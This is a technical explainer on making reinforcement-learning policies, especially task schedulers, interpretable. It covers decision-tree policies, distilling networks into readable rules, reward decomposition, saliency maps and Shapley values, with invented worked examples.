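|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −77 | −205 | −80 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −124 | −221 | −57 |
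| MountainCar (continuous) | 95 | −4 | −10 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −310 | −1343 | −323 |

Hardening the soft tree ruined its performance on CartPole and Pendulum, where it had done well. The researchers also measured the loss across tasks by Cohen's d, which here is the difference between the average rewards of the policy as trained and the policy as read, divided by their standard deviation. A value above 0.8 counts as large. It was 3.126 for the hardened trees and −0.019 for SYMPOL.

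These results show that SYMPOL's tree performs as well in the form people read as it did in training. But SYMPOL did not always match a neural network. On LunarLander, the network scored almost 300 points more. Marton and colleagues say that trees may not be ideal for physical relationships and are better suited to categories. On one grid world with lava to avoid, SYMPOL averaged 0.953 and the network 0.760.

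Scheduling involves both categories and numerical features. A tree can check a job's type with a single test. But if it tests waiting cost and duration separately, it can only approximate the cμ rule, which ranks tasks by waiting cost divided by expected duration, in steps. One test is enough if the tree's designers supply the difference between two tasks' cμ scores as a feature. SYMPOL's benchmarks include no scheduling problem, so how well it would choose between tasks remains an open question.

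#### Finding a wrong rule by reading the tree

SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes after redundant paths were removed, and about 25 of those nodes were tests. The trees are at most seven tests deep, so a person can work out any one choice with at most seven comparisons. Understanding the whole policy takes longer, but in one case it revealed a fault that was not apparent from the reward.

In DistShift, a grid world, the agent has to get past lava to a goal. SYMPOL solved the task when trained with the goal and the lava in fixed positions. The tree showed that the agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, but not to look for the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with unreadable policies. They then retrained SYMPOL with random positions, and the new agent looked for the goal and solved the varied versions.

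A scheduler could make a similar mistake if the urgent jobs in its training data always came from the same customer. A tree that tested the customer's name instead of the deadline would earn full reward until another customer sent an urgent job. Someone reading the tree could spot this test before then if they knew that the customer shouldn't matter.

### Making each question an action

SYMPOL's users have to fix the tree's maximum depth in advance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) instead lets the agent decide how many tests to make before acting. It extends the original decision process so that testing a feature is itself an action, and each test becomes a node in the tree.

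The extended state records a lower and an upper bound for each feature. At the start of each choice, the bounds cover the feature's full range. A question compares a feature with a value inside its current bounds, and the answer narrows them. Suppose the agent must choose between Tasks P and Q, whose urgencies are 0.7 and 0.2.

| Step (invented) | Bounds on P's urgency | Bounds on Q's urgency | Action |
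|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Ask whether P's urgency is above 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Ask whether Q's urgency is above 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | Do P |

Once the agent does P, the bounds return to 0 and 1, and the next choice begins.

The policy receives only the bounds as input, not the actual urgencies, so it always takes the same action for the same bounds, just as a tree always applies the same test at a given node. A trained neural network can therefore be converted into an exact tree. A program starts from the full bounds and looks up the network's action. If the action is a question, the program creates a node and repeats the procedure for both possible answers. If the action is a task, the program creates a leaf.

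Each question has a small penalty, which discourages unnecessary questions. Topin and colleagues also use a separate discount factor, close to 1, for questions. With an ordinary factor of 0.9, asking two questions before doing P would reduce the value of everything that follows by 19 per cent.

The method makes the learning problem larger. In the invented example, one choice between tasks takes three steps. With ten features and three possible comparison values for each, the agent must choose among 30 questions as well as the tasks at every step. Kohler and colleagues calculate that the number of possible sets of bounds grows as (2pd)ᴹ, where d is the number of features, p the number of values per feature and M the maximum number of questions. Ten features, three values and four questions give about 13 million possible sets.

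### Why the agent often learns not to ask

Training can also fail on small problems. In 2023, Kohler and colleagues tested this approach on seven tiny classification tasks, each with 16 data points and two features. A tree with two tests on each path classified every point correctly, but neither of two deep reinforcement learning algorithms consistently found the best tree. A common failure was a tree with no tests at all. Each test brings an immediate penalty and helps only if the agent uses the result well later. Early in training, the agent hasn't yet learned how to use the results, so it learns to stop testing.

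When the researchers calculated values and gradients exactly and stored the policy in a table, training found the best tree every time. Errors in the neural networks' estimates were therefore enough to cause the failure on these tasks.

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, found a second obstacle, which remains even without neural networks. They used a four-cell grid where an optimal policy needs only one test: go right if the agent is in the left column, otherwise go down. Q-learning found this tree in only 3 per cent of runs. When the policy could use the agent's actual position as well as the bounds, it found the optimal policy in 50 per cent of runs, but such a policy is no longer a tree. The runs covered many settings of the algorithm, including poor ones, so the difference between the two rates is more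 informative than either rate alone.

Training is difficult because the policy can't use the full state, a limitation called partial observability. At the top of the tree, the bounds are the same in every state, so the agent's estimate of a question's value is an average over all the states in which it might ask that question. Those states depend on its other choices. For example, if a scheduler starts doing short tasks first, long tasks make up more of the queue, and the value of asking about duration changes. Each improvement in one part of the tree can therefore make the estimates for other parts wrong. Finding the best policy of this restricted kind is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

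The obstacle disappears if the agent's actions don't affect which states come next. Kohler and colleagues showed this for classification, where each new data point is independent of the previous answer and Q-learning consistently found the best tree. The same should hold for a scheduler that receives an entirely new set of tasks at every step, as in Je-Gal and Lee's test with a known score. But most schedulers carry unfinished tasks over to the next step, so their choices affect later states and the obstacle remains.

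Kohler and colleagues advise against further attempts to overcome partial observability. They recommend either copying an expert policy or training trees whose shape is fixed in advance, as SYMPOL does. When they repeated the CartPole experiment of Topin and colleagues, trees trained to copy a network did better than trees trained through questions. However, a fixed-shape tree that is too small can't represent a good policy, and one that is too large needs pruning before people can read it.

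## How is a readable rule extracted from a trained neural network?

Distillation trains a readable policy, such as a decision tree, to reproduce the choices of a trained network. The network returns a choice for any set of waiting tasks, so it can provide the labelled examples that CART and similar algorithms need to grow a tree.

### Behaviour cloning and drift

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning. A researcher runs the network in a simulator, records each state with the task the network chose, and fits a decision tree to these pairs as in any classification problem.

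The tree can fail once it makes the choices itself. Suppose the network never lets more than five jobs wait, so the tree's training data contain no queue longer than that. The tree then makes a few bad choices, and 12 jobs are waiting. It still picks a job, because every state leads to some leaf, but training fitted that leaf to short queues. If the choice is wrong, the queue grows longer and even less like the training data.

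Such errors can add up quickly. Suppose a copy disagrees with its network in 1 per cent of familiar states. Over a run of 100 choices, it would make one wrong choice on average if errors had no effect on later states, but about 37 if every choice after the first error were also wrong. In both cases, the copy would show 99 per cent agreement when measured on the network's own runs.

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) met this problem in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (PIRL), an early attempt to copy a network into a program. They first trained a network to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Their algorithm then searched for a program whose steering and acceleration were as close as possible to the network's. The program had to fit a template in which if-else conditions choose among standard feedback controllers. The search tuned the program's numbers by Bayesian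 optimisation, which ProRL later used without a network to copy.

The search first compared programs with the network only on states from the network's own laps, and in 12 hours it found no program that could finish a lap on either of two tracks. Those states included no examples of how to steer back after straying from the network's path. The researchers then added states from the program's own laps, labelled with the actions the network would have taken there. This time the search found programs that finished on both tracks, with lap times about 13 and 45 per cent longer than the network's.

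### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the general version of this remedy. For a tree that copies a scheduling network, it works as follows:

1. Run the network, record its states and choices, and fit a first tree.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up which task the network would choose in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new tree.
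5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that earned the highest return.

In the invented example, the second round of data includes queues of 12 jobs and the network's choice for each. If the network clears the oldest jobs first when the queue is long, the next tree can learn a test for long queues.

The third step takes little effort when the teacher is a network. Human schedulers, like those whose rules Paleja and colleagues copied, would have to answer thousands of questions about situations that a good scheduler would never have allowed to arise. A network can produce the answers immediately, but they may be poor in states that it seldom reached in training, and DAgger copies them regardless.

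### VIPER's weights

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although some cost far more than others. VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, uses a variant called Q-DAgger that gives each state a weight,

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Here V(s) is the value of the network's choice and the second term is the value of the worst available choice. The weight is therefore the most that a single wrong choice could lose, according to the network's estimates. An error in a state with twice the weight counts twice as much in training.

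| Values of three waiting tasks (invented) | Weight | Loss from picking the second-best task |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.9 and 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10, 3 and 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 10, 9.9 and 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

One error in the second state counts as much as 45 errors in the first. A small tree has room for only a few tests, and the weights lead training to place them where a wrong choice loses a lot. The third state shows a weakness of the formula. Confusing the two best tasks there would lose only 0.1, but the state gets a weight of 9 because of a third task that the tree may never pick.

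Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, write the weight with the average Q value instead of V(s), which gives 0.1 and about 3.7 for the first two states. They compared Q-DAgger with plain DAgger and found no benefit from the weighting. On classic control problems, both methods reduced the weighted loss about equally. On the Atari game Pong, trees of the same size from the two methods performed about equally well on average. This contradicts VIPER's finding, on a different implementation of Pong, that the weights lead to smaller trees.

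Kohler and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from their tree tests, how they limit tree size, or networks with poor Q values. The last possibility matters for schedulers trained by PPO, which produces a probability for each action but no Q values. The usual substitute is the logarithm of the probability, which may not reflect how much return a wrong choice would lose.

### INTERPRETER's editable programs

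The method in that paper, INTERPRETER, distils a network into a decision tree and prints the tree as a short Python program. Each test in the tree can use one feature or the difference between two. This suits choices between tasks, because a single test can check whether P's deadline is earlier than Q's. If the features include the logarithms of a task's waiting cost and duration, a single difference test can also compare the task's cμ score with a threshold.

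Difference tests greatly improved the results. On the Atari games, no tree with single-feature tests came close to the network's score, even with many nodes. However, the number of possible difference tests grows with the square of the number of features. Seaquest has 172 features, such as the coordinates of each object, and therefore 14,706 differences between pairs of features. INTERPRETER first removes features that never change, which leaves 54 features and 1,431 differences.

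Extraction takes a few minutes on a laptop processor with ten rounds of 10,000 steps each. Trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games. In simulated robotics, the trees matched the network on two tasks, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but failed to control two robots that had to walk or hop.

Users can also edit the program. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that should rescue divers, but the game rewards the agent for shooting enemies and not for bringing divers to the surface. Both the network and the extracted program therefore neglected the divers. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program to send the submarine up when a diver's coordinate is above zero. The share of games in which the program rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent. A scheduling engineer could similarly add a line such as "if a hospital order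 is waiting, do it next" above an extracted rule.

Splitting a problem can also help. In Tennis, a single 64-node program could not match the network. Two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, did better than the single program, with a test to choose between them. A scheduler could similarly use separate rules for quiet and busy periods.

### ReShap's linear functions

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) copies networks into three kinds of model and compares the copies. It runs each network for 1,000 episodes, records the states and actions, and fits a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to the full record. It also calculates how much each feature contributes to the network's output, but does not use those figures to fit the copies.

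Logistic regression gives each action i its own linear function of the features,

fᵢ(x) = bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ,

and picks the action with the highest value. The boundary between any two actions is the set of states where their functions are equal, so it is flat. To explain why one action beat another, a reader subtracts one function from the other and sees what each feature adds to the gap.

In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft has to land softly between two flags. In one state, the copied policy scores the left engine at 0.82, the right engine at 0.62, the main engine at 0.50 and doing nothing at −1.93. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 38, 31, 28 and 3 per cent. The left engine scores highest, but only narrowly, and a reader who saw only the chosen action would not know that. The features are physical quantities such as speed and angle, so a reader can understand the terms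 that produce the difference in scores. In the two Atari games the researchers tested, the features are 16 unnamed numbers computed by a neural network, so a reader can check that feature 13 exceeds 0.81 but learns nothing about the game from it.

Applied directly to scheduling, the method would have a separate function for "do the first task in the list", another for the second, and so on. Reordering the list could then change which task is chosen, as with the networks that Je-Gal and Lee criticise. Using the same weights for every task would avoid this and turn the model into a linear priority score.

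The table gives each copy's return as a percentage of its network's return. A2C is another standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Environment and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, deep Q-network | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, deep Q-network | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
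| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, deep Q-network | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression fails because it predicts the action's number and rounds it. When the evidence is split between tasks 1 and 3, a scheduler built this way can pick task 2, which may be unrelated to either.

The last row shows that a rule with higher fidelity can earn a lower return. The tree agreed with the network in 78.0 per cent of states but earned less than half of its return. Logistic regression agreed in only 73.0 per cent and earned almost twice the network's return. Some disagreements evidently corrected the network's mistakes while others caused crashes, and fidelity, measured as the percentage of matching actions, counts both as errors. Drift may also have contributed, since Qian and colleagues train only on states that the network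 visited, but they did not test this.

High agreement can also be trivial. The A2C networks for both Atari games took the same action in every recorded state, so a tree with a single leaf agreed with them perfectly.

Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees to a depth of three so that people can read them, but they report fidelity and return for the full trees. Each printed tree therefore simplifies a tree that already approximates the network. Each leaf shows the share of its recorded states in which the network took that leaf's action, such as 99.7 per cent of 76,141 states for one leaf of the MsPacman tree for PPO. These shares measure agreement only on the states used to fit the tree, and the paper gives no return for the printed trees.

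### TempoNet's formula

*TempoNet* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reduces a learned scheduler to a one-line rule. The scheduler decides which computing task a processor runs next when every task has a deadline. A task's slack is the time left until its deadline minus the processing time it still needs, so a task with 3 milliseconds of slack can wait that long and still finish on time. The system sorts slack into numbered bins, with 0 for the most urgent tasks, and passes the bin number, or slack index, to a transformer, a type of network in which each task's features can affect the Q value of every other task. On a single processor, the task with the highest Q value runs next.

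To summarise what the network had learned, Fu and colleagues tried different weights in a priority score and kept the pair that best reproduced its choices:

score = 0.73/(slack index + 1) + 0.27/(remaining work + 1).

| Task (invented) | Slack index | Remaining work | Slack term | Work term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | 4 | 0.243 | 0.054 | 0.297 |
| F | 3 | 1 | 0.183 | 0.135 | 0.318 |

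Task F goes first. E leads by 0.061 on the first term because it has less slack, but F leads by 0.081 on the second because it has less work left.

This result depends on the unit of remaining work, which Fu and colleagues do not give for the formula. If the unit were ten times larger, E and F would have 0.4 and 0.1 units left. Their scores would be 0.436 and 0.428, and E would go first. Anyone using the formula therefore has to determine the unit and possibly refit the weights.

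In the formula, raising the slack index from 0 to 1 lowers the score by 0.365, while raising it from 9 to 10 lowers it by less than 0.01, so slack matters mainly when a deadline is close. Negative slack also counts as index 0, so a task that can no longer finish on time gets the same slack term as one that can only just make it. As a result, an overloaded processor may spend time on tasks that will miss their deadlines anyway.

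On industrial traces with 600 tasks, the formula and the network chose the same task in 91 per cent of decisions. The network's choice matched that of "earliest deadline first" in 68 per cent and that of "shortest remaining time first" in 71 per cent. Fu and colleagues conclude that the network behaves like a weighted mixture of "least slack first" and "shortest remaining time first".

The 91 per cent agreement with the network is encouraging for such a short rule, but the paper doesn't report how often the network agrees with a plain least-slack rule. That is the natural comparison, since the formula puts 73 per cent of its weight on slack. The paper also mentions no separate traces for testing the formula. Overfitting is probably slight, because only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking, but agreement could still differ under other workloads. The paper doesn't report how many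 deadlines the formula itself would meet either, so a user can't tell whether to replace the network with it.

According to their captions, two other figures in the paper show synthetic or illustrative values that are to be replaced by measurements. Independent researchers should therefore repeat the agreement test before anyone relies on its result.

### A deployed copy and a hypothesis

An extracted rule explains different things depending on whether the rule or the network makes the choices. If an operator replaces the network with the formula, the scores 0.318 and 0.297 are the reason F went before E. The formula no longer has to agree with the old network to explain the choice, although the quality of its choices still matters. An edit to the rule, like the extra line in Seaquest, also takes full effect.

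If the network still chooses the tasks, the formula is a hypothesis about how it chooses, and editing the formula would not change those choices. The network calculates its values from all waiting tasks at once and does not contain the numbers 0.73 and 0.27. In some of the 9 per cent of cases where the two disagree, another waiting task may have changed the priority, an effect that no score based on one task's features can reproduce.

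A copy can behave differently from its network outside the states used to compare them. Verma and colleagues ran their programs and networks on four tracks that neither had trained on. The networks crashed on all four, while the programs finished every race and steered much more smoothly. Someone reading the program to predict what the network would do on these tracks would have been wrong each time. An operator who can deploy the program instead of the network benefits from this difference.

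An extracted program may match every action of the original policy and still use different conditions to choose them. Kohler and colleagues applied INTERPRETER to a rule that a human expert wrote for fertilising maize in a simulator. The rule applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The extracted program applied exactly the same amounts, but it chooses 54 units over 35 by testing the difference between nitrogen and biomass. A farmer who used the program to find out why the field got 54 units would learn that the plants had grown large relative to the nitrogen, whereas the expert's rule applied 54 units because it was day 80.

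An agricultural expert judged the program's features consistent with agronomy, which makes the wrong explanation more convincing. Biomass grows with time, so it can serve as a proxy for the date in the simulator. In a year with poor growth, the expert's rule would still apply 54 units on day 80, but the program might not.

In a similar case from Pong, the network's reason is unknown. One of the six tests in an extracted program used the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's, and the two are 99.9 per cent correlated. The program's choice is weak evidence of which position the network uses, because a tree that tested either one would agree with the network almost equally often. To find out, a researcher has to separate the two positions, for instance by making the opponent stand still after it returns the ball. Kohler and colleagues tested the program in this variant. When they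 replaced the opponent's position with the ball's, the program performed just as well in the normal game and no longer did worse in the variant.

### Agreement on contested choices

Average agreement also doesn't show which decisions the rule and the network disagree on. In many scheduling decisions, one task is both the most urgent and the shortest, and almost any sensible rule picks it. People are unlikely to ask why a task was chosen unless the features favor different tasks, as when F goes before E although E has less slack.

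| Type of decision (invented) | Decisions | Copy agrees with network | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task is both more urgent and shorter | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| One task is more urgent, the other shorter | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All decisions | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

This copy has a fidelity of 95 per cent, but it matches the network on only half of the contested choices between two tasks. If a dispatcher asks only about those choices, half of the explanations will describe a rule that would have picked the other task. Some of the rest will also be wrong, because the copy can make the same choice as the network for a different reason.

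Fu and colleagues do not divide their 91 per cent in this way, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The network agreed with one simple rule in 68 per cent of decisions and with the other in 71 per cent, so the network and both rules must have chosen the same task in at least 39 per cent. If all the formula's mismatches with the network fell among the remaining 61 per cent, the formula would match the network in about 85 per cent of those decisions. Agreement could be lower still where the two simple rules disagree.

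VIPER's weights can widen the gap because they lead training to ignore states in which all tasks have similar values, so a small tree may get many of those states wrong. This is sensible for a tree that will be deployed, but it makes the tree least reliable as an account of the network on near ties. The network's own Q values explain near ties better, by showing that the order of the tasks made almost no difference to the expected return. Errors are more serious on contested choices with a large difference in value, and a fidelity report should give the agreement on those choices separately.

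A researcher can also test a single explanation directly. With E's slack index held at 2, the formula puts F first when E has 3 units of work left and E first when E has 2. The researcher can present both cases to the network, adjusting E's deadline to keep the slack constant, and check whether its choice also switches from F to E. If the network still picks F when E has 2 units left, the formula has the wrong balance between slack and remaining work for this pair.

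## What can be explained if the neural network stays in charge?

An operator may keep a network in charge because no readable copy performs as well. Post-hoc methods can still explain its choices. Some split the network's estimate of a choice's reward into parts. Others vary the network's inputs and measure how its output changes.

### Splitting a Q value by type of reward

Designers often build a reward from several parts, such as penalties for missed deadlines and for energy use, and add them into one number for training. The resulting Q value doesn't show whether the network put a task first to meet a deadline or to save energy. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts separate. The agent learns one Q value for each reward type c, and these add up to the total:

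Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

The agent still picks the task with the highest total. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use an update for each part that is equivalent to

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α (r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a\*) − Q_c(s, a)),

where a\* is the action with the highest total in the next state. Using the same a\* for every part matters. If each part used its own best action, the deadline part would assume a worker who cared only about deadlines from then on, and the energy part would assume one who cared only about energy. No single worker can do both, so the sum would usually be too high.

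Suppose a network is choosing between two invented tasks, G and H.

| Reward type (invented) | Q value of G first | Q value of H first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | −2 | −7 | +5 |
| Throughput | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| Setup | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Energy | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | −1 | −4 | +3 |

The four differences, one for each reward type, make up the reward difference explanation, which *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines as one action's list of Q values minus the other's. G goes first because the network's predicted gains for it on deadlines and throughput are larger than its predicted losses on setup and energy.

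A reward with 20 types would need a shorter answer. The minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds the sum of all the disadvantages. If Δ_c is the difference for type c, it is the smallest set M for which

Σ_{c in M} Δ_c > Σ_{Δ_c < 0} |Δ_c|.

Here G's disadvantages add up to 4. Deadlines alone contribute 5 in its favour, so they are a sufficient explanation. Throughput also favours G, and leaving it out of the short answer doesn't mean it had no effect on the network's choice.

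The method gives the expected gain behind the choice, which a priority score does not. Tasks A, B and C from the earlier example show this if each task's waiting cost counts as a separate reward type.

| Source of waiting cost (invented) | B first, then C, A | A first, then B, C | Saving from B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 36 | 18 | −18 |
| Task B | 4 | 16 | +12 |
| Task C | 15 | 30 | +15 |
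| Total | 55 | 64 | +9 |

Neither the 12 nor the 15 alone outweighs the 18, so the minimal sufficient explanation must include both. The largest saving comes from Task C, which isn't part of the question "why B rather than A?". This saving arises because the worker does C second after starting with B, but last after starting with A. If the worker did A straight after B, there would be no saving on C and the total saving would fall to 6. A reward difference therefore explains a choice together with the policy that follows it.

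### When the reward parts mislead

The method assumes that the reward separates into meaningful parts. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) report in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods either required prior knowledge of the environment to split the reward or performed worse without it. Some rewards have no natural split. Suppose a factory earns a bonus of 10 only if a lorry leaves both full and on time. Designers could count the bonus under throughput or under deadlines. The network would make the same choices either way, but the reason given for them would differ.

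The number of categories also affects the explanation. If the designers in the G and H example split deadlines equally between two customers, each would contribute 2.5, and no single category would outweigh the 4. The shortest explanation would then be either both customers or one customer plus throughput. A user who compares explanations from two systems may mistake differences in how the categories were defined for differences in behaviour.

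Each part of the Q values must also be accurate. Suppose the network estimates that putting G first gains 5 on deadlines and 2 on throughput, but the actual gains are 1 and 6. The total is still +3 and the choice is still right, but the explanation wrongly gives deadlines as the main reason. To catch this, a researcher can simulate both choices many times and record each type of reward. If the network's estimates are wrong, the explanation still describes those estimates, but a user shouldn't treat it as a forecast.

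Lu and colleagues also point out that a reward difference doesn't show which features of the state led to the estimates, so a dispatcher learns that G helps with deadlines but not which due date mattered. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*, tested reward bars on non-experts alongside saliency maps, a common way to show which inputs affect a network.

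### Saliency maps

A saliency map scores each input by how strongly it affects the network's output. Some methods calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each input. Others blur or cover part of the input and measure how much the output changes. For a game, the result is a heat map over the screen, while for a scheduler it could be a table of task features with the influential ones highlighted.

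People easily infer more from these maps than the maps show. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found that they used saliency maps to support 46 claims about agents. Only three of the claims had additional experimental support. The researchers then tested three such claims by changing the state of a game and checking whether the map and the agent's behaviour changed as the claim implied.

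In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. An agent's saliency map highlighted the area around a gap in the bricks, which fits the popular belief that agents learn to aim the ball through such tunnels. When the researchers moved the gap sideways, the highlighted area didn't reliably follow it. In the maze game Amidar, the map highlighted the displayed score. Altering the score changed the agent's reward, often because the agent died early, but barely changed the saliency pattern. The map correctly indicated that the score mattered, but not how. The researchers also measured at most a very weak relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although closer enemies had seemed to attract more.

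Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't establish explanations by themselves. Their experiments are nearly seven years old and cover one training algorithm and two games. Later researchers have made the maps easier to test, but the maps still need testing.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares five methods of making saliency maps on four Atari games. The researchers started with a fully obscured image and uncovered its pixels in order of saliency. If a map is right about which pixels matter, the network's output for its original choice should recover quickly. No method did well on every version of this test. In some versions, random maps did better than every method at its standard settings, although different settings improved the results.

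Huber and colleagues also found that the best method depended on whether they measured the value of the state or the advantage of the chosen action. The difference matters for choices between tasks. Suppose a network gives G a Q value of 12 and H a Q value of 10, and these rise to 22 and 20 when a researcher hides the length of the queue. A map of G's Q value would highlight queue length, even though it doesn't affect the choice. To explain why G went before H, the researcher should measure changes in the gap between their Q values, which here stays at 2.

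*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a model to produce a separate map for each action and reports improved faithfulness in tests against five other methods. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond more directly to the criticism. They add up saliency over whole objects, such as a paddle, and average it over a fixed set of inputs. They can use the resulting profiles to compare agents and follow one agent through training, and can repeat the measurement with other saliency methods. In their experiments, the profiles revealed unintended strategies and reliance on redundant sensory inputs, and corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour. But they agree that a profile alone can't establish that the policy uses a feature, so they also test behaviour.

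### Shapley values

Changing one feature at a time can miss a feature's influence. Suppose a network puts task G first if it is due today or comes from a hospital, and both are true. Removing either fact leaves the choice unchanged, so neither appears to matter.

Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of known and unknown features. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Let v(C) be the network's average output when only the features in set C are known, and let n be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

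φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)),

where the sum covers every set C without i. This is the feature's average contribution over all the orders in which an observer could learn the features.

In the example, suppose each fact is independently true half the time. If neither fact is known, G goes first with probability 0.75. Knowing that one fact is true raises this to 1, so each fact contributes 0.25 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.125.

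#### Effect on the choice and effect on the return

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) apply the Shapley formula separately to the probability of an action, the return it leads to, and an estimate of that return. They show that a feature can matter for one of these and not for another.

Their example is a vehicle that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, but the route to the left is just as short. At the second, the sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles, and a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. Each turn earns a reward of −1, and arrival earns 10. The table gives the Shapley values of the sign's direction.

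| Junction | Effect on probability of the turn taken | Effect on return | Effect on estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the arrow leads the vehicle to turn right but doesn't affect the return, because both routes are equally good. But the arrow lowers the estimated return, because the vehicle sees a right-pointing arrow only when it is far from the destination. The method calculates the effect on return by hiding features only at that junction, while the vehicle sees everything elsewhere.

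The same can happen when two tasks have equal cμ scores. If a scheduler breaks ties by arrival time, arrival time determines which task goes first but doesn't affect the total cost. We need a feature's effect on the choice to explain why a task went first, and its effect on the return to decide whether the feature is worth measuring.

Neither can safely use Shapley values of the estimated return instead. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent. In one position the agent has to block a winning move, and the opponent's two marks have the largest effect on the return. But perfect play always ends in a draw, so every position has the same estimated return and every square gets a Shapley value of zero for that estimate.

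#### Credit for features the network doesn't use

Shapley values depend on how the method handles unknown features. Beechey and colleagues mainly average over the states that the agent encounters and that match the known features. If two features always occur together, either one reveals the other, so both get credit. In the road-sign example, distance gets the same values as direction, although the vehicle never uses distance.

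Suppose half of a scheduler's orders come from hospitals, and these are always due today while the others never are. The network uses only the due date and puts orders due today first. The two ways of handling unknown features give different answers for a hospital order.

| How the method fills in unknown features (invented) | Credit for due date | Credit for hospital |
|---|---|---|
| From states that match the known features | 0.25 | 0.25 |
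| Independently of the known features | 0.50 | 0 |

With the first method, a manager might wrongly conclude that the network favours hospitals. The second method correctly gives the hospital no credit, but it has to run the network on hospital orders that aren't due today. The network has never had such orders as input, and a more complex network might respond to them unpredictably.

Shapley values also hide how features work together. In the earlier additive score for Tasks P and Q, urgency added 1.2 to P's lead, remaining work subtracted 1.2, and their combination added 0.6. If the features are independent and evenly spread, the Shapley values split that 0.6 equally between the two features, so urgency gets +1.5 and remaining work gets −0.9. The total is still 0.6, but a reader can no longer see that P benefits from being both urgent and long.

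Exact calculation becomes impractical because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. A list of ten tasks with four features each has 40 features in total, which gives about 1.1 trillion sets. Beechey and colleagues describe a small Minesweeper board with 16 features as the feasible limit for exact values. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train additional models to predict the values. They prove that a sufficiently flexible model gives exact values if training reaches the best possible solution. In practice, training may fall short of that solution, and errors in the explanation then add to the uncertainty about the network.

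### Causal accounts

An action influence model describes how a choice leads to reward, which feature attribution doesn't do. It uses a causal graph, in which arrows connect variables such as "machine ready", "parts finished" and "orders late". Each arrow is labeled with the action that causes the effect, and equations fitted to experience estimate the size of the effect. To explain why a scheduler set up a machine for blue parts, the method follows the arrows from that action to a reward. The setup makes the machine ready, so it can finish the parts and prevent a late order. A contrastive explanation compares this chain with the one for the rejected action.

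Such an explanation gives a purpose for a choice, but that may not be why the network made it. Suppose one network chooses the blue parts to prevent a late order, and another always chooses whatever is first in the list. If both choose the blue parts in the same state, the graph gives the same explanation for both. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* partly addresses this with a decision tree copied from the policy. The graph also needs variables that people have already defined. Lu and colleagues note that this requirement limits the earlier causal method, by Madumal and colleagues, to discrete settings.

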